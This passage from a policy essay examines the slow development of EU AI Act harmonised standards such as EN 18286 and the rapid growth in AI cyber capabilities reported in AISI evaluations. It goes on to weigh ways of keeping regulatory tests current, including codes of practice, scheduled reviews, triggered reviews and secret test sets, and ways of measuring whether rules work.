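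CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was nearly 41 months after the request. *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, counts 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. But the published ones include technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, and following these creates no presumption of conformity with the Act.

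Work on robustness is further behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists a project on accuracy and robustness that began in September 2025, with a German draft planned for January 2027. The committee seems to have divided the work since then, because DIN lists a separate project on accuracy that began in August 2026, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives the original document's subject as transparency. None of these listings shows which document now covers robustness.

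#### A shortcut and its cost

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up delayed AI standards by publishing them without a formal vote if the enquiry is favourable. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an "exceptional and temporary measure" and says they will address comments from the enquiry in the next version.

The shortcut probably helped EN 18286, which came out six months before the end-of-January 2027 date given in an earlier listing for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*. The drawback is that a standard may be published with a real fault that a critic found during the enquiry. Companies could then spend money on meeting the first version and have to change their systems for the second. This risk is tolerable for a quality management standard, but an error in a robustness test could let unsafe products through until the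 committee corrects it.

#### The effect on the law

The late standards were an official reason for postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* explains that the Commission first proposed starting the duties after a transition period once the standards were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Parliament and the member states turned the latest dates into fixed ones. The delay is meant to give policymakers more time to prepare standards, tools and guidelines, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Banks, which use AI for credit scoring, welcomed the change, according to Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026).

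The extra time may not be enough. EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to legal effect, even with the shortcut available. If the three drafts that reached enquiry in May 2026 take as long, they will have legal effect in spring 2027, and makers will have about seven months to apply them before the first high-risk rules start. At that pace, a robustness draft that reached enquiry on 1 January 2027 would have legal effect on 16 December, two weeks after those rules start.

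#### Who is in the room

A company that helps write a standard can steer it towards methods the company already uses. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21. It found that 55 per cent represented companies or consultancies, 16 per cent came from universities and 9 per cent from civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. Head counts are a crude measure of influence, and a committee without engineers from industry would write worse standards. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says the consumer body ANEC also worked on EN 18286 from the beginning.

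Outsiders have trouble judging the balance. CEN and CENELEC do not have to publish participants' names or meeting minutes, according to the complaint described in CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a trade union publication meant to widen participation, says that all ongoing projects are confidential. The Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, considers these issues significant because harmonised standards are part of EU law. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to ensure more transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

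### How fast capabilities move

In 2025, AISI reported that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. At that pace, it would have grown about 35-fold in the 41 months that the first European standard took.

Capabilities also spread quickly from closed models to open ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the gap in July 2026. AISI gave models 70 short cyber tasks, ranging from those suited to a technical novice to those suited to an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI then looked for an earlier closed model with a similar average score and measured the time between the two releases.

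GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, performed about as well as February's Claude Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. AISI also ran each model ten times on its 32-step simulated attack, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got about as far in the attack as Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older. AISI concluded that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

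The small token budget might have hidden a larger gap, but the open models matched the same closed models when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens. But on the longer attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of cyber capability, so its gap on long attacks was wider than the headline range. The comparison also used closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. Kimi K3 failed every exploit task in July, which suggests that open models had not yet matched those jumps.

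A gap of several months is very short for a regulator. If a government restricts a closed model because of its hacking ability, it may have half a year before people can run a similarly capable open model without restrictions. The open model may also be far cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could afford about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek.

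#### A test that aged in two years

The same 32-step attack shows how quickly a benchmark can stop being useful. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, an unofficial wiki page that summarises AISI's results, reports that the best model averaged 15.6 steps by March 2026, up from fewer than two for the best model 18 months earlier. No public model had finished the attack by then. In a later AISI evaluation, summarised on its *Blog*, GPT-5.5 became the second model to solve one of its multi-step simulations from start to finish. In July, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps.

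The test can still rank weaker models, but within about two years it was no longer useful for finding out whether AI could carry out such an attack at all. If lawmakers had passed a law in March restricting any model able to complete all 32 steps, they would have seemed to be planning well ahead, but by the end of July the law would have applied to a model that people could download.

Testers can't simply replace old tasks with harder ones, because they could no longer measure change. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks in the study of open models so that it could compare the results with earlier ones.

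### Can rules keep pace?

Many people conclude from such figures that detailed regulation of AI is hopeless. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A rule about AI is useful only if it fits what AI can currently do.
2. What AI can do changes substantially within months.
3. Laws and consensus standards take years to write.
4. So a rule will be out of date by the time it applies.
5. Governments should therefore not make detailed rules for AI.

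The first premise is true of a pass mark on a cyber benchmark, but not of many other rules. A duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours doesn't depend on how capable the model is, and neither does a ban on giving an AI agent control of the breakers. EN 18286 will probably go out of date slowly for the same reason, since a company needs to record and correct its faults whichever model it sells.

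The second premise holds for hacking and many other things frontier models do, but it is weaker for a small model that reads the sensors on an electrical transformer.

The European delay supports the third premise, but lawmakers can move faster when they want to. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and the resulting European Union *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect in July 2026. Besides postponing the high-risk rules, it bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the developer has reasonable safeguards against this. The regulation cites the spread of such tools since the AI Act and the Act's clause on reviewing its bans. The EU thus responded to a new harm in about eight months. It helped that the harm was obvious and almost nobody defends it in public, which is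 not true of most disputes about robustness.

#### Fixed outcomes, flexible methods

The usual reply to the argument is that a law should set the required outcome and leave the test method to a standard, which is easier to revise. For example, the law might require a safety device to keep working when a sensor is faulty, while the standard specifies the test recordings and the pass mark. Engineers can then update the standard without new legislation.

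This is a good design and answers most of the argument, but the AI Act already uses it. The Act set the outcomes in 2024, and the supposedly flexible documents came late. The Digital Omnibus also attributes the problem to delays in common specifications, which the Commission can write itself when no suitable standard exists. Moving the details out of the law makes them quicker to change only if someone has the staff, authority and deadline to change them.

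The design also moves some political decisions from public debate in parliament to confidential meetings of a standards committee. The choice between four misses and ten, for example, affects how many transformers catch fire and how many makers can stay in business. Until the committee finishes, the maker has only the words "as resilient as possible" to go on, and may not learn what they mean until a regulator or a court objects.

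Judging AI by outcomes also works poorly for disasters that must not happen even once, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Governments need to test for these risks beforehand, and the tests will become outdated. The pace of AI development is therefore a good reason to keep test sets and pass marks out of statutes, but a much weaker reason to drop the duty to test.

### Ways to revise the tests

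Governments have several ways to keep the changeable parts current:

| Method | Speed | Openness | Legal certainty | Influence of large companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | About a year | Fairly high if the drafts are public | Moderate | High, because they can refuse to sign |
| Early public drafts | Saves time later | High | None until someone adopts the draft | Moderate, because they can pay people to comment |
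| Scheduled review | Depends on the interval | High | High between reviews | Moderate, because they know when to lobby |
| Event-triggered review | Fast once the event occurs | High if the trigger is public | Lower, because the date is unknown | High if they control the trigger |
| Refreshed secret tests | Weeks to months | Low | Moderate if the pass mark is public | Low if the tester writes the questions |
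| Classified thresholds | Potentially fast | Very low | Low | High for companies that officials consult |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models came out in July 2025, less than a year after the AI Act entered into force. The Digital Omnibus confirms that codes give no presumption of conformity, although the Commission presents this one as a practical tool comparable to a harmonised standard. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve codes through a formal legal act. A code is therefore easier to revise but carries less weight in court. That trade-off is reasonable for frontier models, because a standard that took 41 months would describe models no longer in use.

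NIST has tried publishing text early with its "zero drafts", including one on AI testing. It writes a draft, asks the public for comments and then offers the result to a standards body. The committee starts with a text that outsiders have already criticised, which should shorten the later rounds. European working drafts go to national experts in confidence, so most outsiders first see the text at the enquiry. Under the shortcut, that may be too late to change the first version of the standard. Publishing the working drafts would cost little, though CEN and CENELEC might object that their members partly fund the work by selling standards.

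Scheduled reviews are effective. If everyone knows that the pass mark for substation boxes will change every second January, manufacturers can plan for the change and regulators are unlikely to forget it. The schedule should differ by layer, because reviewing the principle every year would waste time, while a cyber benchmark needs review more often than every five years.

A trigger is better for sudden jumps in capability. A rule could require a review within 30 days of any open-weight model completing AISI's 32-step attack. Qiao and colleagues similarly recommend setting capability thresholds in advance and reassessing risks regularly. It matters who can set off the trigger. The Commission first proposed that the high-risk rules would take effect once the standards were complete, so companies on the standards committee could have delayed their own duties by working slowly, though only until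 the final date. An independent tester's result is harder for companies to delay.

If test questions are secret, the tester can replace them without changing any rule. The maker still deserves to know the format, the metric and the pass mark, and the tester can publish retired questions. New questions may be harder, which the tester can check by running the same models on both sets. If a reference model scores 80 on the old set and 72 on the new one, a pass mark of 80 has unintentionally become stricter, and the tester could lower it to about 72 or explain why it has not.

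Officials can change a classified threshold, such as the one in the American pre-release review, as soon as a new model makes it obsolete. Outsiders can't tell whether officials have done so, whether the new threshold is sensible or whether a company persuaded them to change it. A government could at least publish when and why it last revised the threshold without revealing the threshold itself.

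A published standard, reviewed every two years, and a secret set of recordings would probably work well for the substation box. A frontier model needs a code of practice, new secret tasks several times a year and a public trigger for emergency reviews. The model's developer would have less legal certainty than the maker of the box, but the model's abilities are also much harder to predict.

### Measuring whether the rules work

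Updating a rule does not necessarily improve it. In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute published *Measuring Up*, which found "little evidence about whether governance interventions are achieving their intended aims". *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (Horton, 2026) reports that current approaches often measure whether organisations have published principles or completed risk assessments. Governments less often measure whether harm has fallen. The institute wants clearer definitions of success, shared metrics and continuous monitoring. *Getting the Measure of AI* (Hoffmann), from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, also calls for metrics based on real-world outcomes.

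A government that required robustness tests for substation boxes could measure whether the boxes now miss fewer failing transformers, which would be more useful than reporting that 95 per cent of makers had filed their results. To find out whether the rule caused any improvement, the government could introduce it a year earlier in some regions and compare them with the rest.

Serious accidents may be too rare for this comparison. If similar regions had two fires with the rule and four without it, a result at least that favourable would occur by chance 34 per cent of the time. Near misses are more common. If inspectors found 20 missed faults in the regions with the rule and 40 in the others, a result at least that favourable would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

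Few governments collect such data for AI. Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries they examined had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The study relied on public documents, so it may have missed some private reporting systems, but outside researchers could not use the data from those systems anyway.

The institute also calls measuring governance "inherently political", because the choice of what to count reflects a society's priorities. A utility might count missed faults, while its customers care more about power cuts from false alarms. New reporting duties can make a rule look like a failure at first, since people start reporting problems they used to ignore. A regulator should therefore read the reports as well as count them. If inspectors keep finding the same kind of missed fault, the next test set should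 include it.
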